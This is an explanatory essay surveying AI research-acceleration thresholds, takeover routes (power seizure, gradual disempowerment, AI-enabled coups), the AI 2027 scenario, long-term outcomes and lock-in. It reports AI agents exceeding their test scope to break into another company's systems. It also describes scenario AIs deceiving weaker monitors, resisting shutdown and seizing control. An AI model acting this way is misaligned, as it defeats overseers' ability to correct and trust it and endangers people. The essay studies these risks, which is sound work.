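In May, before the threshold became a pressing issue, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

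In its August risk report, Anthropic maintained that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident about this because its models were reaching the top of the tests it used. Anthropic sounded even less certain in a private version that METR read, where it admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

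Anthropic's position changed in November, as it prepared to sell shares. Cotra quotes a filing from early that month in which the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought METR's findings showed that it already had. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It was still evaluating what that implied. McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis and new security measures within weeks.

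A doubling by METR's measure could fall short of Anthropic's threshold, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period that may have been unusually slow, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. But the threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so it can be met before the company has measured a doubling.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. According to second-hand accounts, OpenAI rated a model High in a November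 2026 system card, its report on a model's abilities and risks. If OpenAI still uses the 2025 definition, that rating requires the model to be an excellent assistant but doesn't require progress to have doubled.

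## How could an AI come to run human affairs?

An AI could outperform people at every intellectual task without controlling anything. It might have no money, legal rights or body, and its developers might still be able to switch it off. To run human affairs, it would need people or machines to carry out its decisions.

People who expect AI to take control often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human with no education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which supports Hanson's point about culture. Humans can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no such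 control over human evolution.

Greater ability could lead to control in at least three ways. AI could seize power against human opposition. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Or a few people could use AI to overpower everyone else, then perhaps lose control of it.

### Seizing power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and so decide the world's future, as KatjaGrace (2014) explains in the reading group post *Superintelligence 7*. Dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*. For example, a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its rivals' cities, but it can't rule those rivals if they can strike back.

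In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Such a lead would normally be too short to let a project dominate the others, but an intelligence explosion could make it matter far more. If two projects follow exactly the same path one month apart, the gap in their abilities widens as progress accelerates.

| Time for software efficiency to double | Advantage from a one-month lead |
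|---|---|
| 4.5 months (about the recent pace) | 1.17 times |
| 1 month | 2 times |
| 1 week | about 20 times |

If progress later levels off, the second project reaches the same level a month after the first. The leader therefore has to use its advantage while the gap is wide. It could also lose its lead earlier if a rival stole the system or a government took it over.

In a guest contribution to a post by Katja Grace, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread instead of giving a small group control. The group can normally gain more by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself, and even with better tools, it does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Leading AI companies now have much larger budgets, and by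 the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase.

A commenter replied that the project wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it could steal what others produced or overpower their armies. Christiano thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. But he allowed for an exception if AI research unexpectedly became the most valuable resource, because a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90% before anyone reacted.

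An AI might also be more willing than a human group to use a decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world with them. One commenter, building on Bostrom's remarks about risk aversion, suggested that people would refuse a gamble with an even chance of world domination or destruction, while an AI that cared only about the size of the possible gain might accept it.

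Even if an AI could take control of human affairs, whether it would try depends on its goals. The outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists two further premises of his argument. The *orthogonality thesis* is that an AI's intelligence puts few limits on what its final goals can be, so a very intelligent AI need not have good ones. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that AIs with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same things as means to those goals, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off.

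Carlsmith's version of the argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
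3. It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with serious effects, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

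In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that all six were true. A year later, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Separating the premises helps show where the argument could fail. A company might build powerful systems that don't seek power, which would refute the third premise. The fourth could also come true without the fifth, because a trillion-dollar disaster would probably lead governments to act. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, adds that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well until its developers trusted it, so there might be no early disaster to warn them.

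Carlsmith's fifth premise covers the combined effect of many AI systems, so it doesn't require a single AI to defeat the world. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, though a fast takeoff would leave people less time to correct early failures. He compares power-seeking AI systems with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up, but the AI systems would actively work against the people trying to contain them.

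Some evidence now suggests that AI agents will exceed their authority in order to do well at a task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their assigned scope and broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, because agents with a narrow goal took access that nobody had given them. The incident also shows that a leading company can fail to contain its own agents. But learning how a test is scored is very different from seeking lasting power over people, and the incident provides little evidence about whether such agents could keep control once humans tried to stop them.

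### Handing over power

AI could also gain control without breaking any rules. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies, governments and ordinary people could hand control to AI through many separate decisions, most of which would make sense to whoever made them. No AI would have to plot against humans or suddenly become much more capable.

People influence economies and governments deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need is much of the reason the systems serve human interests. A government that lets its people starve, for example, eventually runs out of taxpayers and soldiers. Every past society has depended on human work, so nobody has seen what happens when that need disappears.

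In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most of what the economy produces is therefore made by people for people to use. If AI did the work instead, people would lose the wages that let them decide, through their spending, what companies produce.

Several pressures push companies to hand work and decisions over to AI. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, a company that insists on human approval for each one falls behind its competitors. AI workers need no rest, and a company can copy them for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to follow labour laws and pay taxes on wages, while few comparable rules apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job soon, they have less reason to spend years learning it.

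Similar changes could affect governments and culture. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it doesn't need, and AI could help it watch and persuade them. People might spend more time with AI companions and with AI-made books or films. These changes would reinforce one another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that protect workers, then replace more of them once those laws are weakened.

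Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their influence shrinks. For example, if the economy grows tenfold while people's total income only doubles, their share of all income falls by four fifths, and most production serves something other than people. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, much as wealthy newcomers can price residents out of a town.

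This route requires AI that can replace people in nearly all important work, and competition strong enough that anyone who holds back from using it falls behind. People could prevent this outcome by using their political power before they lose it. Voters could tax AI companies and distribute the money, or require that a person make certain decisions. Losing economic importance also doesn't automatically mean losing political rights. Pensioners still vote after they stop working, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich. But these examples are only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

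*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could cause political unrest or a collapse in demand, and either might interrupt the building of data centres. The process could therefore stall, although a society in such a crisis might also give AI more authority in the hope that it would restore order.

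Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because an AI that faithfully does what its company wants will help the company replace its staff. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the overall outcome.

### A coup with an AI workforce

A few people could also use obedient AI to take power for themselves. Anyone who seizes a country normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government working, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that these refusals would matter much less if advanced AI could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs.

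The people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are those who already control powerful institutions, such as heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. An insider at an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to that insider, then wait until the government and army depended on those systems. Or a small group might keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan the coup, hack its opponents and design weapons. An intelligence explosion would make this last method more dangerous by widening the gap between that group's AI and everyone else's.

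Better alignment could make this route easier if alignment only means that AI reliably obeys its owner. A plot is more likely to fail if AI systems refuse illegal orders, if outsiders can check them for hidden loyalties, and if other institutions have similarly powerful AI. Until robots can replace soldiers and police, the plotters would also need many people to cooperate.

They might not stay in charge for long. One commenter on the post argues that people who attempt such a coup have to trust AI to carry it out and can't easily use other people to control the AI. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power they had told it to take.

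### AI 2027, a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines these routes in a detailed, month-by-month story of one possible future, centred on a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. When the authors published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for general AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

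OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. The last column of the table shows how fast its algorithms improve compared with research that uses no AI.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solve well-specified coding problems quickly | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly match the top human research engineers | 3 times |
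| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Write code better than any human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Leave most of the company's researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 times |

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. By August, China is about two months behind, and the American government believes slowing down would be too risky. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. People can barely follow the research, so they rely on Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4. But Agent-4 reasons in a form that Agent-3 can't understand, and it can make its work look good.

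Agent-4 doesn't share OpenBrain's goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. As a result, it aims to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it gives human preferences almost no weight. *AI 2027* stresses that these goals are a guess, because nobody knows what goals such a system would have.

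The story branches in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find signs, but no proof, that Agent-4 is working against them, and the public finds out. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Stopping would shrink their lead over China.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. By December 2027, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Officials increasingly follow its advice because it is so useful, and they let it direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories because they fear China. China's own AI can't be trusted either. The two countries then adopt a joint AI system that is supposed to keep the peace but inherits the goals of both untrustworthy systems. In 2030, once the robot economy can run without people,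 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. Researchers confirm that Agent-4 is misaligned and shut it down. They replace it with systems whose reasoning they can read, and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humans survive and become rich, but a handful of officials and executives now control the superintelligence, so the good outcome depends on how they use it.

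In the race ending, by the time the AI uses force, people have already let it advise leaders and given it the factories and robots it needs. The weak point of the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 lets the committee cut it off. A system that capable might see the decision coming and talk people out of it. It could fail to do so if it were brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or if the committee acted before it found out. *AI 2027* notes that the hopeful ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

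In early 2026, AI Futures compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined, and averaging each one separately gives 75%. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than in the scenario, while its market value and AI scores on a well-known coding test had grown more slowly. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

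The comparison also found that AI was speeding up software research less than the story had predicted. In the story, the speed-up reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's later work on Anthropic suggests that the actual speed-up may since have reached that level, because by Cotra's reasoning the company's software was improving two to three times as fast as before by October 2026. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that had studied the models behind the story and expected slower progress, also found many specific predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later. But all of this evidence concerns the early part of the story, and its account of Agent-4's goals and of what governments would do about them is still untested.

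### Objections and replies

In these scenarios, the AI is clever, has millions of copies, and works for institutions that already have power. The common objection that intelligence isn't power addresses only the first of these. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would take control simply by being clever, since the cleverest people rarely run countries and a brilliant adviser can be ignored.

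An AI could gain more power through human allies. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, when a few hundred men under Cortés and another small force under Pizarro brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Some objected that the Spanish had help from local rebels and from diseases to which the Spanish were immune. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have help too. Its takeover might look like a war between groups of humans, with the AI advising one side and somehow ending up in charge. But the Spanish needed an empire with angry subjects, and an AI would need similar divisions to exploit.

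Physical work also takes time. An AI needs people or robots to run factories and power stations, and its computers would stop running if it killed the people who maintain them before robots could replace them. This makes a takeover within hours very hard to believe, unless taking over only means disabling things. It is a weaker objection to a takeover that lasts years. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, more than two years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the attack on humans, and people spend that time building the robots that will replace them. The delay gives people a chance to notice the danger, unless the AI has persuaded them that there is none.

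Rival AI systems might keep each other in check. Hanson and Christiano both doubted that one project could out-invent the rest of the world, and Kokotajlo (2019), summarising the case against a single winner, adds that weaker projects would form coalitions against the leader. Later events give this some support. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but AI Futures found that the top American companies were at most about two months apart. A later scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

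KatjaGrace adds that even if all copies of an AI were collectively far more capable than humanity, they might not act together. Different companies and governments could control different copies and use them against each other. In a 2007 talk that a commenter transcribed, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said he thought humans would be too slow to monitor AI. He hoped AI systems could monitor one another under a kind of constitution and stop any that broke its rules.

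But competition protects people only if some of the competing systems are on their side. If all of them had goals that conflicted with human interests, they might prefer a deal with each other to a damaging fight, as the American and Chinese systems do in the race ending. Competition also drives the gradual route, because it puts companies and countries that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. And if progress became fast enough, a rival one month behind might be too weak to stop the leader.

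Finally, defence may keep pace with attack. In *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of Agent-2 can search for weaknesses in software faster than human defenders can respond, but defenders with the same AI could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before an attacker got in. In 2014, Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

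How well this defense works depends partly on who gets the best systems first. In the story, OpenBrain says it isn't releasing Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but it really wants to focus on its own AI research. The rest of the world has to defend itself with older AI. Some attacks are also harder to defend against than others. A company can repair software within hours of finding a flaw, while a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer to test, manufacture and distribute. Defenders would also need AI they could trust. If they suspect the most capable system, they have to use a weaker one to monitor it, and in the story Agent-3 can no longer tell what Agent-4 is doing.

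## What positions could humans be left in?

If AI came to run human affairs, people could end up anywhere from comfortable to extinct. The cosmologist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) contains a well-known list of twelve scenarios, some of which involve no AI takeover. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them.

The table compares the scenarios by who makes the decisions, how people fare, and whether humans could reverse the arrangement. It starts roughly where humans have the most say and ends where there are no humans left. Some scenarios include cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, and uploads, which are digital copies of human minds. Conn's summaries contain little about reversal, so the last column is mostly inferred from who holds power.

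| Scenario | What happens | Who decides | How people fare | Could humans reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | People, cyborgs and uploads | Well | Yes |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life, like that of the Amish | People | Safe from AI, but without modern technology | Yes, over generations |
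| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research | A few people | Under constant watch | Hardly |
| Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use it to produce vast wealth | Whoever controls the AI | Well or badly, depending on the controllers | The controllers could, while the AI stays confined |
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights | Property owners, human and machine | In peace, with whatever they own | Probably only if the machines agreed |
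| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes very little | People, except about advanced AI | Robots help them, but technology stops advancing | No |
| Protector God | A hidden superintelligence makes people happy and lets them feel in charge | AI, though people believe they do | Happily | No |
| Benevolent Dictator | AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules | AI | Well, in most people's opinion | No |
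| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive | AI | Unhappily, like zoo animals | No |
| Descendants | AI replaces humans, who see it as their worthy successor | AI | Contentedly, until they die out | No |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | AI | Extinct | No |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out before anyone builds superintelligence | Nobody | Extinct | No |

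Egalitarian Utopia has no superintelligence. According to the consultancy Innovation Vista's summary of the book, people there have no incentive to build one.

### Being comfortable and being in charge

People could live well without having any say, as in Benevolent Dictator. They could also suffer under an all-human government, as in 1984, and many would probably prefer the dictator. In Protector God, people would wrongly say that they controlled their own lives.

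Humans could also keep formal authority while AI made the real choices. For example, a parliament might still vote on every budget, but AI would write the budgets and no human would understand the economy well enough to draft an alternative. If members voted no, they would only get another budget from the AI. Kulveit and colleagues would count these members as disempowered, even if the constitution still gave them control of the budget.

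Delegating a decision does not by itself disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can go back to human engineers if it still employs some. If it dismissed them all decades ago, its legal right to switch the AI off is of little use, because it has no engineers to take over.

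Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist and eight routes to a takeover, according to how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Most of these futures involve giving up control, and Globaia considers the bad ones irreversible. But the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely they are, because splitting one scenario into five would change the balance.

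The Future of Life Institute also asked readers which of Tegmark's futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should control it. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, charted the answers of the first 14,866 people. The results can't show what the public wants, because people chose whether to take part. The survey accompanied a book about AI, so many respondents were probably already interested in the subject. The scenarios' names may also have influenced them, since "Egalitarian Utopia" sounds more attractive than "1984".

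A later survey of American adults, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), found that three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. People who agree on how companies should build AI could still disagree about which of the twelve futures they would like to live in.

### Outcomes missing from Tegmark's list

The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* sorts futures with a series of yes-or-no tests. It separates AI takeovers by how people fare:

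- People are better off than in 2025. The AI need not be benevolent, because its own goals might happen to be close to human ones, or people might benefit from technology it developed for itself.
- People are worse off than in 2025, but most would still rather be alive than dead.
- Most people would rather be dead. The post ranks this below extinction.
- More than 99.9% of the population disappears within 100 years.

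The post also includes a scenario in which a misaligned AI never takes over, perhaps because human controls work. A commenter doubted that this could last, and the author was unsure how to rank the scenario. The commenter's doubt seems justified, because the controls would have to keep working against every later, more capable system.

Another of its categories is AI that obeys only the company or government that built it. Enslaved God allows for this but leaves open who controls the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, rejects the common view that humanity either fails to align AI and loses power forever, or succeeds and uses AI to solve everything else. One reason it gives is the risk that the people who control AI will use it to take over. The forum post ranks rule by AI's creators above even a beneficial AI takeover, but that depends on who the creators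 are, since a cruel ruler with obedient AI could be worse for people than an AI with no interest in them.

An AI might also live off human work, as a ruler lives off taxes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that a superintelligence is misaligned, greedy and stronger than humans, and argues that it might still take only part of what they produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people produce 100 units a year. An AI that takes everything gets 100 once, because people then flee or stop working. An AI that takes 40 gets 40 every year. If it values each year's income at a fraction d of the previous year's, its total is:

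40 + 40d + 40d² + … = 40/(1 − d)

This is more than 100 if d is above 0.6, so a patient AI does better by leaving people with most of what they make. The paper argues that people might even restrain an AI that cared nothing about the future by threatening to produce only enough to survive on. Both arguments apply only if what people produce is worth taking. If robots could produce more on the same land, the AI would lose little by driving people off it.

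Tegmark's two violent endings also leave out some ways humans could die. In Conquerors, AI kills people on purpose, and in Self-destruction, humans destroy themselves without superintelligence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) also covers cases in which states, other institutions or individuals use AI to kill everyone, and cases in which everyone dies without anyone intending it.

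### How the takeoff affects the outcome

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reduces the possible outcomes to three questions. Does transformative AI arrive (probability p₁)? If so, does it take over (p₂)? If it does, are its goals misaligned with human flourishing (p₃)? The tree has four endings:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p₁ |
| Transformative AI, but no takeover | p₁(1 − p₂) |
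| Takeover by aligned AI | p₁p₂(1 − p₃) |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | p₁p₂p₃ |

This usefully treats a takeover by aligned AI as a separate possibility, since good goals don't guarantee that humans stay in charge. But the paper assumes that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, which seems wrong. People could use obedient AI to make weapons that kill everyone or to set up a permanent dictatorship.

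The tree also leaves out how many powerful systems there are. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, asks whether a slow takeoff would produce a single dominant power, and if so, whether that power would be benevolent. A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely, because even a short lead becomes a large advantage. Bostrom calls a world with one supreme decision-maker a *singleton*. That decision-maker could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government.

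The next table shows where each combination might lead. These are tendencies, and a group of rival AIs could merge or make a deal.

| Whose interests does AI serve? | One dominant system | Several rival systems |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God or Gatekeeper | Libertarian Utopia, or humans and AI sharing decisions |
| Only its owners | Permanent rule by a few people | Rival blocs, with life depending on where a person lives |
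| Its own | Conquerors, Zookeeper or an AI that taxes people | Gradual loss of influence, or a deal among the AIs at human expense |

An aligned singleton could rule openly, rule in secret or mostly leave people alone, depending on how much it values human self-government. An AI trained only to make people happy would have no reason to let them make mistakes. Developers would have to decide in advance how much freedom to protect, or build an AI that lets people settle the question later.

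Speed also affects how much people can decide for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thinking wouldn't speed up with the technology, so leaders would have a strong reason to let AI decide. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that a true growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. People might therefore have to choose between the fastest possible growth and keeping a say in decisions. A slow takeoff gives them more time to set rules, but they can also get used to relying on AI during that time.

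### Why an early outcome might last

*Here Are The Pathways* defines *lock-in* as some feature of the world becoming stable for centuries or longer. Human regimes have rarely lasted that long without major changes, because rulers die, their successors have different ideas, and soldiers and officials change sides.

AI could remove these weaknesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that general AI would make it possible to perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values. Institutions run by AI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Computers can copy a file exactly and compare the copies to find errors, whereas each human generation has to teach its values to the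 next.

Advanced AI might also let people make promises they can't take back. Two governments could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely, or a single government could commit to retaliating against an attack even if that also hurt its own people. If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could defeat it, and its first constitution could last for an extremely long time.

A misaligned superintelligence could make its own rule permanent simply by stopping humans from regaining control or changing its goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that humans could never do either once someone activated such a system. This assumes that the system is already strong enough to stop them when they discover the problem. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people discover it before the AI is that strong.

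Lock-in could be harmful even if AI did exactly what its designers wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI trained in the 1960s. It would have absorbed moral failings that many people at the time saw nothing wrong with, and if it had run the world, it might have preserved them. People in the future may find today's values just as flawed. But lock-in could also protect people, for example by guaranteeing that humans always keep a vote.

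Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument covers what would be technologically possible, not what is likely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. Events this century would then settle a good part of how well things go, but later generations would still settle most of it. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists possible causes, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgment, and he isn't confident that such events will happen.

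Goals would be hardest to make permanent during the intelligence explosion, because each AI system would have to pass its goals on to a more capable successor. This is the same alignment problem that humans face with AI. Small errors in each generation could add up to a large change after twenty generations. Lock-in therefore looks more plausible after progress has levelled off and the systems in charge no longer need to replace themselves.

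Robin Hanson, who argued against a sudden takeoff in 2008, has a different reason to doubt that any lock-in would last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, which is too far off to matter to anyone now alive. He also notes that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A government that could do this could also make its own values permanent, unless people kept a way to remove it.

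## What would keep humans involved in running things?

If AI could run human affairs without people, they would keep a share in decisions only if something other than being needed protected that share. AI might still gain from human work, law might make cooperation more profitable than conflict, or designers might have built AI to seek human direction. Some of these protections would keep people alive and prosperous without giving them any say.

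### Jobs for people when AI is better at everything

People could keep their jobs even if AI did every job better, because of *comparative advantage*, a principle from the economics of trade. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than someone else would.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith gives an example. With a certain amount of computing power, AI can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000. A human doctor can provide one worth only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering instead. If the doctor can't do engineering, the choice looks like this:

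| Who sees the patient | Value of the appointment | Value of the engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

It makes sense to hire the doctor even though the AI is five times as good at medicine, because computing power is scarce and people don't need any of it to live. Smith argues that hiring people would still make sense if computing got cheaper, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, and using it for ordinary jobs would mean giving up those uses.

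Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith explains that horse feed was getting cheaper when motor vehicles arrived, but horses also needed city land and human care, which had become more valuable for other uses. People still keep horses for pleasure, as the forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, but there are far fewer horses than before the car.

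Humans and AI both need energy and land. If AI made these expensive enough, the doctor could still earn $200 an hour but be unable to afford food. Smith therefore favours limiting the energy and land that data centres use, but he thinks the limits might be unnecessary. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so chips may run short before energy does. Smith assumes that humans own the AI and can regulate it. After an AI takeover, they might not be able to impose limits.

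Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a more general objection. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that a person gains enough to live on. The argument uses a standard formula for economic output, Y = A L^a K^b W^c, where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

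wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 (illustrative values), and that AI can replace people in every job, including physical ones. If AI makes the supply of labour a hundred times larger and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 16% of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall only to 63%, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. Technology would then have to become just 1.6 times as productive to restore the old wage.

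Wages could rise for years after general AI arrives. Epoch AI expects them to fall eventually, because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labour became scarce again. AI workers would remove that floor if they needed less energy than a human body. The Epoch AI post's rough guess is a one-in-three chance of wages below subsistence before 2045 and a two-in-three chance before 2125.

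People could survive such low wages if they owned shares in AI companies or received money from the state. But even a good wage wouldn't give them a say in running things, just as working horses were useful for thousands of years without having any control over where they went.

Human workers can refuse to work, but a strike is powerful only if it costs the other side a lot. In Smith's example, if the doctor went on strike, the AI could carry on with its engineering and leave the patient untreated, and total output would fall from $2,200 to $2,000 an hour. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people in work long after they have lost most of their bargaining power.

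### Teams of humans and computers

People would have a stronger position if they contributed something that AI lacked. Chess was long the favourite example, because in "centaur" or "freestyle" chess a human and a computer playing as a team could beat a computer playing alone.

According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human in centaur chess usually decided which program to trust when several disagreed, rather than adding chess judgment. Then the programs became so strong that this stopped helping. Newer programs work on quite different principles, so choosing between them matters again, but another program now makes the choice.

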